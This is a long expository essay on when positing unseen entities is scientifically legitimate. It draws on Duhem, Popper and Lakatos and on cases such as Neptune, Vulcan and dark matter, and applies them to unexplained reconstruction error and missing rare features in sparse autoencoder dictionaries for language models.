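The distance $r$ cancels, so the speed stays constant. The law also ties that speed to the mass of ordinary matter, using one value of $a_0$ for all galaxies without fitting a halo to each one. Observed galaxies follow this relation closely. Before astronomers had good measurements of faint, diffuse galaxies, Milgrom also predicted that they would show especially large discrepancies, and they do. Supporters of dark matter have to explain these regularities through how galaxies form inside their halos, and they disagree about how fully they have succeeded.

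MOND does worse on larger scales. In galaxy clusters it leaves about half the mass unaccounted for, so its supporters also need some unseen matter. The original formula did not account for the microwave background. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version in 2021 that fits it, but this version adds new fields that behave very much like dark matter in the early universe. On present evidence, the case for dark matter is considerably stronger, mainly because one quantity of unseen matter fits many different observations. If MOND's success in individual galaxies is only a coincidence, it is still unexplained.

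Nobody knows what dark matter consists of. Neutrinos were once a natural candidate, since they are numerous and hard to detect, but they are too light and moved too fast in the early universe for galaxies to have formed as astronomers observe them. For decades the leading candidate has been a heavier particle that interacts very weakly with ordinary matter. Experimenters look for it with tanks of liquid xenon deep underground, where a passing particle might strike a nucleus and produce a flash of light.

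The most sensitive of these experiments is LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), in a former gold mine in South Dakota. In 2025 its researchers reported no sign of dark matter in 280 days of data. For a particle about 40 times as heavy as a proton, this rules out cross-sections above about $2 \times 10^{-48}$ square centimetres, a limit roughly 30,000 times smaller than the cross-section Cowan and Reines first reported for the neutrino. In December 2025 they added a search for lighter particles, based on 417 days of data, and again found none. The detector picked up signs of neutrinos from the Sun, which will make any faint signal from dark matter harder to recognise.

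Researchers have occasionally claimed to detect dark matter. In November 2025 Tomonori Totani of the University of Tokyo reported a halo of gamma rays around the centre of the Milky Way that colliding dark matter particles might have produced. Other researchers had not confirmed the result by the end of that year, and ordinary astrophysical sources are difficult to rule out.

LZ is due to run until 2028, but a null result would not settle whether dark matter particles exist. Cowan and Reines knew from Fermi's theory how large a cross-section to expect, so a sufficiently sensitive detector that saw nothing would have counted heavily against the neutrino. For dark matter, the astronomical evidence shows how much there is and roughly where, but not whether its particles interact with xenon at all. Each null result rules out some candidates but leaves others that interact more weakly or in ways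 a xenon detector would miss.

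## When a posit is independently testable and when it only absorbs a failure

Le Verrier posited Neptune to explain anomalies in Uranus's orbit, then used much the same reasoning about Mercury to posit Vulcan, which does not exist. Philosophers of science have tried for more than a century to say when an addition to a theory is worth pursuing and when it merely protects the theory from a failed prediction.

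### Duhem's problem

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing what. The classic account is by Duhem (1954), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an English translation of work that the French physicist published in 1906. Duhem argued that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also rely on other laws, on facts about the particular case and on theories of how their instruments work. Gillies writes the argument out for Newtonian astronomy:

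$$(T_1 \wedge T_2 \wedge T_3 \wedge T_4 \wedge A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore} \qquad \neg(T_1 \wedge T_2 \wedge T_3 \wedge T_4 \wedge A)$$

Here $T_1$ to $T_4$ are Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity, which make up the core theory. $A$ is all the auxiliary hypotheses, such as the masses of the planets and the assumption that astronomers know of every large one. $O$ is the predicted path of Uranus. When Uranus leaves that path, at least one of the five premises must be false, but the argument doesn't show which one.

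Duhem gives an example from optics. Franz Neumann held that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should produce a certain pattern of light and dark bands. He found no such bands and rejected Neumann's view. Henri Poincaré then showed that one could keep the view by giving up a different premise, that the brightness of light depends on the vibration's kinetic energy rather than its potential energy.

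The faulty premise may also concern the measurement. In the nineteenth century William Prout proposed that all atoms are built out of hydrogen, so that atomic weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was 35.5. Lakatos (1968) points out in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that this contradicted Prout only if the chemists' purification procedures left a single pure substance. In fact, purified chlorine was still a mixture of two kinds of atom, about 76 percent with a weight of 35 and 24 percent with a weight of 37, which gives an average of 35.5. Chemists could purify and weigh the gas as often as they liked, but they were still wrong about what it consisted of.

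A dictionary with a large reconstruction error presents the same problem. The core theory is the linear representation hypothesis. The auxiliary hypotheses are that the dictionary is wide enough to have a latent for every feature, that every feature is sparse and one-dimensional, and that training finds the right directions and strengths. Together, these hypotheses imply an error close to zero, so at least one of them is false. Researchers can give up the assumption about width by positing rare features, sparsity by positing dense structure, or one-dimensionality by positing curved features. A nonlinear component would contradict at least the strong version of the core theory, which critics of the dictionary framework would question first.

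Ruling out all but one of these explanations would not establish the remaining one. In the nineteenth century, François Arago thought that measuring the speed of light in water would show whether light was a stream of particles or a wave in a medium. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which seemed to settle the question in favour of the wave. Duhem objected that nobody had shown these were the only two possibilities, and that James Clerk Maxwell had since found a third, an electrical disturbance.

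Duhem thought scientists eventually settle such disputes by good sense, though he admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides usually claim to have it. Later philosophers looked for a more definite criterion.

### Testability, progress and "ad hoc" hypotheses

In 1934 the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper proposed that an auxiliary hypothesis should make the whole system more testable, not less. He measured a theory's content by the observations that would contradict it. Exempting Mercury from Newton's laws would have broken his rule, because no observation of Mercury could then have counted against the theory. Le Verrier's 1846 proposal of Neptune satisfied it, because failing to find a planet in the predicted part of the sky would have contradicted Newton's theory combined with his hypothesis.

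However, someone could follow this rule for ever without learning anything. Lakatos (1970), in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, tells a story about a physicist who finds a newly discovered planet straying from its calculated path. The physicist proposes that an unseen second planet is disturbing it. Astronomers spend three years building a telescope big enough to see this planet and find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite sent to look for the cloud detects none, so he suggests that a magnetic field upset its instruments. Another satellite, sent to look for the field, finds nothing either. Nobody concludes that Newton was wrong. Either someone proposes yet another hypothesis or people forget about the matter. Every proposal is testable, and physicists would have celebrated any of them as a triumph for Newton if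 it had succeeded.

Lakatos, a philosopher who had worked closely with Popper, concluded that we should judge a series of theories instead of a single theory. A series is theoretically progressive if each version predicts some new fact that the previous version did not. It is empirically progressive if observations also confirm some of these predictions. A series that lacks either kind of progress is degenerating. The physicist in the story makes theoretical progress with every proposal but no empirical progress.

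Whether a prediction is new depends partly on what rival theories predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the return of Halley's comet as one of Lakatos's main examples. Astronomers without Newton's theory might have noticed that a comet came back at regular intervals, but they could not have calculated so precisely when and where it would appear.

Lakatos also answered Duhem, arguing that when several premises conflict with an observation, scientists should try replacing each in turn and keep the change that brings the largest gain in confirmed predictions. In Mercury's case, adding new bodies to the solar system brought no such gain, while replacing Newton's law with Einstein's led to the confirmed prediction that starlight bends near the Sun. But Lakatos thought scientists may reasonably keep a theory that has failed some tests until they have a better one.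 He thought nineteenth-century astronomers were right not to abandon Newton's theory over Mercury, even though it turned out to be wrong.

Scientists often call a hypothesis "ad hoc" if its only purpose is to rescue a theory. Lakatos distinguished three senses of the term. A change to a theory is $\text{ad hoc}_1$ if it predicts nothing new, as when someone exempts Mercury from the law of gravity. It is $\text{ad hoc}_2$ if it makes new predictions but observations have confirmed none of them, as with Vulcan. It is $\text{ad hoc}_3$ if it has no connection with the ideas that guide the research, even if some of its predictions come true. Hall's exponent of 2.00000016 was $\text{ad hoc}_3$ because nothing in Newtonian physics suggested that number.

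These definitions do not easily fit Einstein's explanation of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the extra advance for more than fifty years, yet most physicists regarded it as excellent evidence for his theory. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos's in London, proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if the scientist did not construct the hypothesis to explain it. Lakatos adopted this definition and applied it to the Copernican revolution.

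John Worrall, another colleague, made the criterion more exact by asking whether the scientist used the fact to fix some part of the theory. Hall used Mercury's advance to fix the exponent in his law, so the advance could not support the law. Worrall later added that it does support a narrower claim, because Mercury's orbit is good evidence about the exponent if gravity follows some power law.

Einstein's case does not fit this standard perfectly, because Mercury's orbit influenced which theory he ended up with. In 1913 he applied an earlier version of his theory to Mercury and obtained only 18 arcseconds a century, which was one of his reasons for abandoning that version. But the final theory gave him no number to adjust, and it could easily have failed too.

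The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum questioned whether Popper's main example of an ad hoc hypothesis was in fact ad hoc. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. They sent light back and forth along two perpendicular arms of equal length and looked for changes in the difference between the travel times. They saw nothing like the change they expected. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that an object moving through the ether at speed $v$ shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, where $c$ is the speed of light. This contraction was exactly enough to hide the effect, and Popper cited the hypothesis as an auxiliary one with no testable consequences of its own.

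Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did have one. If the arms have lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, the shrinkage makes the difference in travel time

$$\frac{2\,(L_1 - L_2)}{c\,\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

If the interferometer's arms are equal, shrinkage along the direction of motion makes the difference in light's travel time zero at any speed, which agrees with Michelson and Morley's result. If the arms are unequal, the difference should vary over the year as the Earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike tested this in 1932 and found no such variation. The hypothesis of shrinkage alone was therefore wrong, although physicists could still save the ether by supposing that moving clocks also run slow.

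Popper accepted the correction, but replied that ad hocness is a matter of degree and that the shrinkage hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity. This seems fair, but it concedes that people can be wrong about what their own hypotheses imply, and that a posit may look untestable only because nobody has worked out a test for it.

### How much a successful prediction is worth

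The case for independent predictions can be made without defining "ad hoc". Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of these probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the evidence should change the odds between the hypotheses.

For Neptune, let $H$ be the hypothesis that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, and let $R$ be the hypothesis that there was an unseen planet but it had nothing to do with the residuals. On $R$, the planet could have been anywhere along the ecliptic, the circle around the sky near which the planets move. The probability that it would lie within one degree of a stated longitude, on either side, is

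$$\frac{2}{360} = \frac{1}{180}$$

Suppose that if $H$ was true, Le Verrier's calculations had an even chance of being that accurate. The likelihood ratio is then $0.5 \times 180 = 90$. Someone who thought $H$ was a tenth as probable as $R$ before the search should have thought it nine times as probable afterwards.

This calculation treats all longitudes as equally likely, ignores latitude and assumes that astronomers would have found the planet wherever it was. The even chance is a guess. The one-degree window also seems chosen to fit the result, since Galle found the planet 52 arcminutes from the predicted longitude and nobody had settled on one degree beforehand. If we use the 10-degree margin that Le Verrier gave in June 1846 instead, the probability on $R$ rises to 20 in 360, or 1 in 18. With a probability of 0.9 on $H$, the likelihood ratio falls to about 16, which is still substantial.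 $R$ also assumes that there was a planet to find. The ratio would be larger against the hypothesis that the law of gravity was wrong, which gave no reason to expect a planet.

The residuals in Uranus's orbit could not separate the hypotheses, because astronomers had designed each one to fit them. Every hypothesis that fit made the residuals probable, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these was close to 1. The same is true of reconstruction error. Rare features, dense structure and a mistaken framework would all leave some error, so its presence does little to favour any of them.

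### Vulcan, the neutrino and Planet X as hard cases

Vulcan satisfied Popper's rule, because astronomers knew when to look and what to look for. But Le Verrier kept adjusting the orbit when the planet failed to appear. If someone can fit an orbit to almost any dot on the Sun, a report of a dot is about as likely without the planet as with it, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however many reports arrive.

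Replacing Vulcan with small bodies or dust was a more defensible change. Astronomers could no longer test the idea by watching for transits, but they could still look for other effects of the material's gravity, as Newcomb did. Popper's idea that a hypothesis can be more or less ad hoc fits this case better than a simple division into ad hoc and legitimate.

The neutrino raises the opposite difficulty, since for years nobody expected to detect one. Fermi's theory gave physicists a different test, the number of electrons emitted at each energy in beta decay. They already had this test when Bethe and Peierls's calculation in 1934 might have led a strict follower of Popper to dismiss the neutrino. Between Pauli's letter of 1930 and Fermi's theory, the neutrino did little more than account for the energy that seemed to be missing from beta decay. It was reasonable in those years to be sceptical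 of the idea and to keep working on it.

Supporters of Copernicus had to wait much longer. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax, but nobody could see it. Copernicans replied that the stars were extremely far away. This absorbed the failure, but it also implied that a good enough instrument would reveal a small shift. Astronomers first measured one in 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. By then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they had long regarded the Earth's motion as established on other grounds.

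A confirmed prediction has to concern the property that would produce the discrepancy. For a planet, this is its gravitational pull, which depends on its mass and distance. For a missing feature, it is the vector that the feature adds to the activation on the tokens where the error occurs. The prediction confirmed for Planet X was about its position. Lowell gave two possible positions, and Tombaugh found Pluto six degrees from one of them. Only 24 of the 360 degrees lie within six degrees of either position, so the likelihood ratio for that match was at most 15. But Pluto had about one three-thousandth of the mass that Lowell had predicted from the disturbance of Uranus. Such a small mass was almost impossible on his hypothesis, which more than cancelled the modest support from the position.

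### Four questions to ask about a dictionary

For a posit about reconstruction error, these criteria come down to four questions:

1. What does the posit predict besides the error?
2. Did its proponents make the prediction beforehand?
3. Would a rival posit predict something different?
4. What result would lead its proponents to drop it?

In the toy network from earlier, with features for French, legal vocabulary and tenancy disputes, the dictionary has no latent for tenancy disputes, and on one token the error is $(0, 0, 4)$. Suppose a researcher proposes that the dictionary has missed a tenancy feature. She can predict that the error will be large on other texts about landlords and tenants and small elsewhere. She can also predict that a wider dictionary will have a latent along $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and that removing the component along that direction from the activations will make the network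 worse at continuing such texts but not others. The size of the effect also matters. If a new latent reduced the squared error only from 16 to 15, it would be like Pluto, too small to explain the discrepancy that prompted the search.

Predicting in advance matters because a dictionary offers many chances for accidental matches. If each of 16,000 latents had a 1 in 180 chance of seeming to match a posited concept by accident, about 89 of them would do so. Researchers can also choose the layer, the dictionary width and the threshold for a match after seeing the results. On Worrall's view, an old result still counts as long as nobody used it to build the posit. Writing the prediction down beforehand is the simplest way to show that nobody used the result.

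Otherwise one has to know how the researchers arrived at their proposal. Allan points out in *Imre Lakatos* that, in Lakatos's approach, a theory's scientific standing depends on its history. For a dictionary, that history includes discarded versions of the posit and failed training runs, which a published paper need not mention.

Comparing a posit with its rivals often suggests an easy test. An error that seems to come from a missing feature could instead come from a penalty on the size of latent values, which makes latents too small. Suppose a token contains only French, with a strength of 3, and the penalty reduces the French latent to 2.5. The error is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, which points along a latent already in the dictionary, so adding 0.5 back to that latent removes it. No change to the two existing latents can remove the error of $(0, 0, 4)$, because both have a zero in the third place.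 Anyone with the dictionary can check which kind of error they have before positing anything.

The question about dropping a posit comes from Popper, who thought that intellectual honesty requires people to say in advance what would change their minds. Lakatos thought this was too strict for core theories, since a failed prediction can always be blamed on an auxiliary hypothesis. Popper's requirement is much more reasonable for a single posit, since Le Verrier could have given up Vulcan without giving up Newton's theory of gravity. A researcher who believes in rare features could name the dictionary width at which particular latents should have appeared, and drop that claim if they did not. Without such a number, she can always answer that the dictionary is still too small, which puts her in the same position as the physicist in Lakatos's story.

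### Where the comparison with astronomy weakens

Interpretability researchers have every weight and activation of a network and can remove a component and run the network again on the same text, whereas Le Verrier could not remove Neptune to see whether Uranus returned to its expected path. They can also train a small network on data with known features and check whether a dictionary finds them. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor who must diagnose a patient without cutting him open, unlike a watchmaker, who can take out the parts and examine them one at a time. On this comparison interpretability looks more like watchmaking, so researchers have less reason to be patient with an untested posit than physicists had with the neutrino.

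Still, a network can't be taken apart into features the way a watch can be taken apart into wheels. Researchers can measure every number in an activation and still divide it up wrongly. There may not be a single right way to divide it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that complex systems generally allow several useful decompositions, depending on what one wants to explain. If so, whether a feature exists is a less straightforward question than whether a planet does. But Williams and colleagues also propose judging decompositions by how well they support prediction and intervention, which is much the same as what the four questions test. A posit can fail those tests even if several decompositions would pass.

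Astronomers did not choose how much Uranus would deviate, whereas researchers create part of a dictionary's error through the sparsity penalty. The amount is easy to work out for a single feature whose direction the dictionary has exactly right. If the feature has strength $a$ and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the latent's value $f$, training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, as long as $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, every active latent is too small by 0.5, as in the French example.

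A penalty on the number of active latents avoids this shrinkage but causes a different error. Using the latent reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so the total loss is lower without it whenever $a^2$ is less than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 0.9 adds 0.81 to the squared error every time it occurs, even though the dictionary has a perfect latent for it. Someone who saw only the error might look for a feature that the dictionary already contains.

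Astronomers' own errors also created false evidence: much of the case for a tenth planet came from an incorrect value for Neptune's mass, later corrected using spacecraft data. Dictionary researchers can check for this kind of error more easily because they know the penalty and can change it. They can keep the dictionary's directions fixed, recalculate the values of the active latents without the penalty, and see how much error remains. They should not include all the latents, since 16,000 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions can usually combine to give any activation exactly. To check for features that the penalty has left out, researchers can separately let a few more latents become active and see whether familiar ones return.

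A wide dictionary can also reduce the error without finding any structure. Le Verrier fitted fewer than a dozen unknowns to his observations. A dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, has about 75 million adjustable weights. The lookup table described earlier needed an infinitely wide dictionary, but one latent for every training example would be enough to memorise the data.

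Researchers usually reply by measuring the error on text that the dictionary did not see in training. This catches memorisation, but it does not show that the latents correspond to features. Suppose the activations were arrows of length one, pointing in every direction of a plane equally often, with no features. A dictionary of 10 evenly spaced directions, using the nearest one for each arrow, would have an FVU of about 3.2 percent. With 100 directions, the FVU would be about 0.03 percent. The drop would be the same on new arrows, because the larger dictionary covers the plane more finely. Falling error on unseen data is therefore weak evidence for missing features. Researchers could make a better comparison by training the same kind of dictionary on artificial activations with similar overall statistics but no features, and counting only how much more the error falls on the real activations.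 They can also check whether a second dictionary, trained from a different random start, finds the same latents, and whether changing those latents affects the network's output as the posit predicts.

Perhaps the most serious difference is in the theories that the posits protect. When Uranus strayed, Newton's theory had a record of more than a century and a half of successful predictions, and it made sense to suspect the list of planets first. Suppose a core theory has probability $c$ of being true, its auxiliary hypotheses have probability $a$ of all being true, independently of the core, and a prediction fails exactly when something among them is false. After a failure, the probability that the core theory is false is

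$$\frac{1 - c}{1 - ca}$$

With $c = 0.99$ and $a = 0.8$, this is about 5 percent, so the error is almost certainly in the auxiliary hypotheses. With $c = 0.6$ and the same $a$, it is about 77 percent, so the sensible reaction to the same failure is quite different.

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows the right value of $c$ for the linear representation hypothesis, though it is surely well below the value for Newton's theory. Williams and colleagues note that researchers often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field has yet to settle its basic theory and methods, and they call the idea that networks are built from features a working assumption. The best reply is that many of the posits do not need the strong version of the hypothesis. A claim about rare features requires only the weak version, that many features are linear, which Sharkey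 and colleagues judged to have decent support. Even a strong record does not guarantee that the auxiliary hypotheses are at fault. Blaming them was a mistake in 1859, although Newton's theory had by then added Neptune to its earlier successes.

A more general objection to the comparison is that five famous cases, chosen by people who know how most of them ended, are a poor sample. Historians remember Neptune because it was there, and nobody has counted the forgotten posits that made a good prediction but turned out to be false. Successful predictions can also be lucky, as Peirce said of Neptune, and philosophers still argue about which ones were. *The Case of Early Copernicanism* (Crupi 2025) considers whether the early followers of Copernicus were lucky or were vindicated by successful predictions. According to Schindler's *Beyond footnotes*, Lakatos held that a theory of scientific method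 should make rational sense of as much of the history of science as possible, without expecting to explain all of it, and five cases fall far short of that standard.

The main support for the four questions is the likelihood calculation, which works the same way for a planet, a particle or a latent and does not depend on how many past posits turned out to be true. The historical cases alone would be a weak basis, but they illustrate ways to go wrong, including adjusting the prediction afterwards and confirming the wrong property. They also show that the questions cannot identify the true posits in advance. The answers for Vulcan, the planet proposed inside Mercury's orbit, would have been nearly as good in 1859 as those for Neptune in June 1846, and only searches could show which planet was real.

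## Rare features that larger dictionaries would find

In the toy network with the missing tenancy feature, a third latent along that feature's direction would remove the error, so the obvious way to reduce reconstruction error is to widen the dictionary. How well this works in real networks depends partly on how many features existing dictionaries have missed. In July 2024 Chris Olah argued that the number could be enormous.

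### Olah's argument

Olah's note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?" appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic had recently trained a dictionary that resolved 13 million features in Claude, its language model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and where its streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If Claude has a feature for each of them, it has at least a hundred undiscovered features for every neighbourhood. He took this to suggest that there are at least two orders of magnitude more features in total, each correspondingly rarer in text.

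He gave two other hints of rare features the dictionary had missed. Claude knows who Chris Olah is, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. Networks may also have features for particular pieces of memorised text, and these features could be very numerous and almost never active.

Olah thought that rare features might be the vast majority of all features, but that they are less important because they seldom occur. He used "dark matter" in its original astronomical sense, for any matter that astronomers could not observe directly but whose influence they could observe, rather than for the exotic substance that most of them now mean. He compared interpretability to the cosmology of the early twentieth century. He thought that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find unless someone discovered a far more efficient way to train dictionaries.

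The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a network has a feature for a coffee shop because it knows about the shop. The network could instead represent the shop by activating features for coffee, San Francisco, a particular district and part of a name. A thousand features allow about 41 billion combinations of four, so a network can know about many more things than it has features. The estimated total also depends on San Francisco being typical. If places made up 1 percent of the 13 million features, a hundredfold increase in places alone would only roughly double the total. People and memorised text would add more features, but Olah did not estimate how many.

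Still, the proposal has testable consequences. As dictionaries get wider, they should gain latents for common concepts before rare ones, so a dictionary of a given width should have latents for most concepts above some frequency and for few below it. If missing features cause the error, it should fall towards zero as width increases. The latents that a wider dictionary adds should represent features the narrower one lacked, rather than split features it already had.

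### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested the first of these predictions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), two months before Olah's note. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it, took the five latents most active on the last token, and checked whether a description of any of them singled out that concept. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, for example, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

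For the frequency study, the researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in the training text. Common concepts usually had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. Engels and colleagues summarize the result by saying that a concept's frequency predicts whether the dictionaries learn it.

The threshold was fairly sharp. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that had not died in training). The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were live (probably the source of Olah's 13 million), so its threshold was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When Templeton's group rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for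 all three dictionaries nearly coincided. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

This result is unusually precise for the field, but it could occur even if the network did not have a feature for each concept. A dictionary that merely sorted activations into clusters, as the evenly spaced directions did for the featureless arrows in the plane, would reduce squared error most by giving clusters to common words first. "Ytterbium" would get one only when the dictionary was very wide. Activations for a single word resemble one another whether or not the network has a dedicated feature for it. So the study shows convincingly that dictionaries lack latents for rare concepts, but it is much weaker evidence that the network has a rare feature corresponding to each missing latent.

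### Whether the error falls to zero

The second prediction has fared worse. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that the training loss of dictionaries for several small models kept falling as the dictionaries grew to a few million latents. This agrees with Olah's proposal, but an error can keep falling without approaching zero. To check whether it approaches zero, researchers fit a curve to the errors of dictionaries of different widths and see where it levels off.

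Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this for GPT-2 small and a family of models up to GPT-4. They expected the curve to head for zero, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. But in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* they report that adding a constant made the fit substantially better. Their formula has the form

$$L(n, k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

where $n$ is the dictionary width, $k$ is the number of active latents per token, and $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, while the constant $B$ depends only on $k$. With their coefficients for GPT-4, $B$ is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128. At 16 million latents the formula gives total errors of about 0.30 and 0.23, so the constant already accounts for two thirds of the error in one case and three quarters in the other.

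Gao's group suspected that activations contain a spectrum of components, some with much less structure than others. As an extreme case, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The error on the noise fell as roughly $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for the real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and about 34 million times as many for noise. The error from a noise-like component would therefore look almost constant over any range of dictionary sizes that anyone is likely to try.

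Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to Google's open dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active latents per token. Shi and colleagues give the result as

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

Each doubling of the width removes about 20 percent of the second term and leaves the first untouched.

| Latents | Error from the formula | Part that falls with width | That part as a share of the error |
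|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 40% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 26% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.033 | 15% |
| 33,554,432 (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.011 | 6% |

Going from about 16,000 latents to a million removes 9 percentage points of unexplained variance. A further increase from there, by a factor of 32, would remove only 2 more. If the error that additional latents remove is the error caused by missing features, then missing features account for a good part of the error in a small dictionary but little of it in a large one.

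How much the missing rare features add to the error depends heavily on how quickly features become rarer, which Olah's count doesn't determine. Suppose a network has 1.3 billion features, all equally strong when active, and a dictionary has latents for the 13 million most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i$, the missing 99 percent of features carry about 21 percent of the total squared length, ignoring overlaps. If it is proportional to $1/i^{1.3}$, they carry about 0.5 percent. The second exponent is closer to Engels's fit, because under these assumptions it makes the error from missing features fall as $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of latents.

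### Why a fitted constant is not a proved floor

None of this shows that 18.6 percent of the variance would stay unexplained however large the dictionary. The formula has three adjustable numbers, and Google released dictionaries of only seven widths for that layer. A power law with no constant, drawn through the formula's values at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, differs from the formula by only about 0.01 halfway between them. At a billion latents the power law would give 0.12 and the formula 0.19, but nobody has measured the error at that size.

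Training can also change the shape of the curve, because wider dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. Gao's group kept the share of dead latents in their largest dictionary down to 7 percent, but they ran out of computing power before training it for as long as their method required. If the widest dictionary on a graph is undertrained, the error will appear to level off.

At least some of the apparent floor also reflects how many latents the researchers allow to be active at once. If 100 features are active on a token and the dictionary may use only 32 latents, it has to leave something out even if it has a perfect latent for every feature. Very wide dictionaries can partly get around this by having latents for common combinations of features. In Gao's fit, the constant falls as $k$ rises, though slowly, and the formula stops applying when $k$ gets close to the number of dimensions.

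Rare features could even produce the plateau themselves. Suppose a network has ten billion features for memorised text, all about equally rare, which together account for 18.6 percent of the variance. A dictionary that used a million latents for them would remove only a ten-thousandth of that share, so the error would look flat. Olah's proposal could therefore still be true, but because a flat curve would not count against it, the proposal needs support from other evidence.

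*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the fits from single layers to whole networks, using 844 of Google's dictionaries that cover all 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, too few to estimate a constant, so the paper fitted a power law without one at each layer. The exponent varied considerably with depth. It was low in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, within about 0.03 of Gao's value of 0.181 for GPT-4 at the same relative depth.

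At the six layers with at least three widths, Zaher and colleagues could also fit a constant, whose size followed the geometry of the activations, including their curvature. How often a text mentions ytterbium does not depend on the layer, so the frequency of concepts in the text cannot by itself explain why width helps more at some layers than at others, though different layers may represent different features. Zaher and colleagues say that they would need more widths at every layer to find out whether the error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary. They also caution that Google did not train all the widths for equally long, so their fits describe this set of dictionaries rather than fully trained ones.

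Gao's group found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. One would expect this if larger models learn more features. But larger models usually also have more numbers in each activation, which would make reconstruction harder even without more features.

The other observation comes from Engels and colleagues, who compared errors token by token. Large dictionaries mostly struggle on the same tokens as small ones, and one can predict the size of a large dictionary's error fairly well by multiplying the small one's by a constant. If a few missing features caused most of the error, a wider dictionary that found some of them should clear up certain tokens and leave others as they were. A more even decline suggests either that difficult tokens contain many missing features at once, or that most of the error has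 another cause. (Engels's group favours a component that the dictionaries do not learn at any width, and separates it from missing features by asking how much of the error is a linear function of the activation.)

### New features or finer copies

A wider dictionary usually has more specific latents. These may represent features that the smaller dictionary missed, or they may be narrower versions of latents it already had, which is called feature splitting. For example, several latents for apostrophes in different contexts may replace a single apostrophe latent.

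Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by "stitching", or adding latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding a latent should lower the reconstruction error if it carries something new and raise it if the smaller dictionary already represents the same thing. A second French latent in the toy dictionary, for example, would count French twice and give 6 where the activation has 3.

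Shi and colleagues found both new and familiar latents in larger dictionaries. They report that adding a latent to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error if its direction was unlike any already there, and that adding all such latents lowered the mean squared error by about 10 percent. So small dictionaries miss things that larger ones find, as Olah's proposal requires. But Shi and colleagues also point out that similarity between directions varies continuously, so the line between new and familiar latents is partly a matter of choice.

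Some latents will also look new by chance. As a control, Leask's group trained two dictionaries of the same size, 3,072 latents, from different random starts. Six percent of the latents in the first dictionary had no close match in the second.

Their second experiment tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are basic units. They took the 49,152 latent directions of a dictionary for GPT-2 small and trained another sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", to rebuild them from a smaller set of 2,304 directions. The meta-SAE used about four of these for each latent direction and explained 55 percent of the variance in the latent directions. The pieces often made sense. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people.

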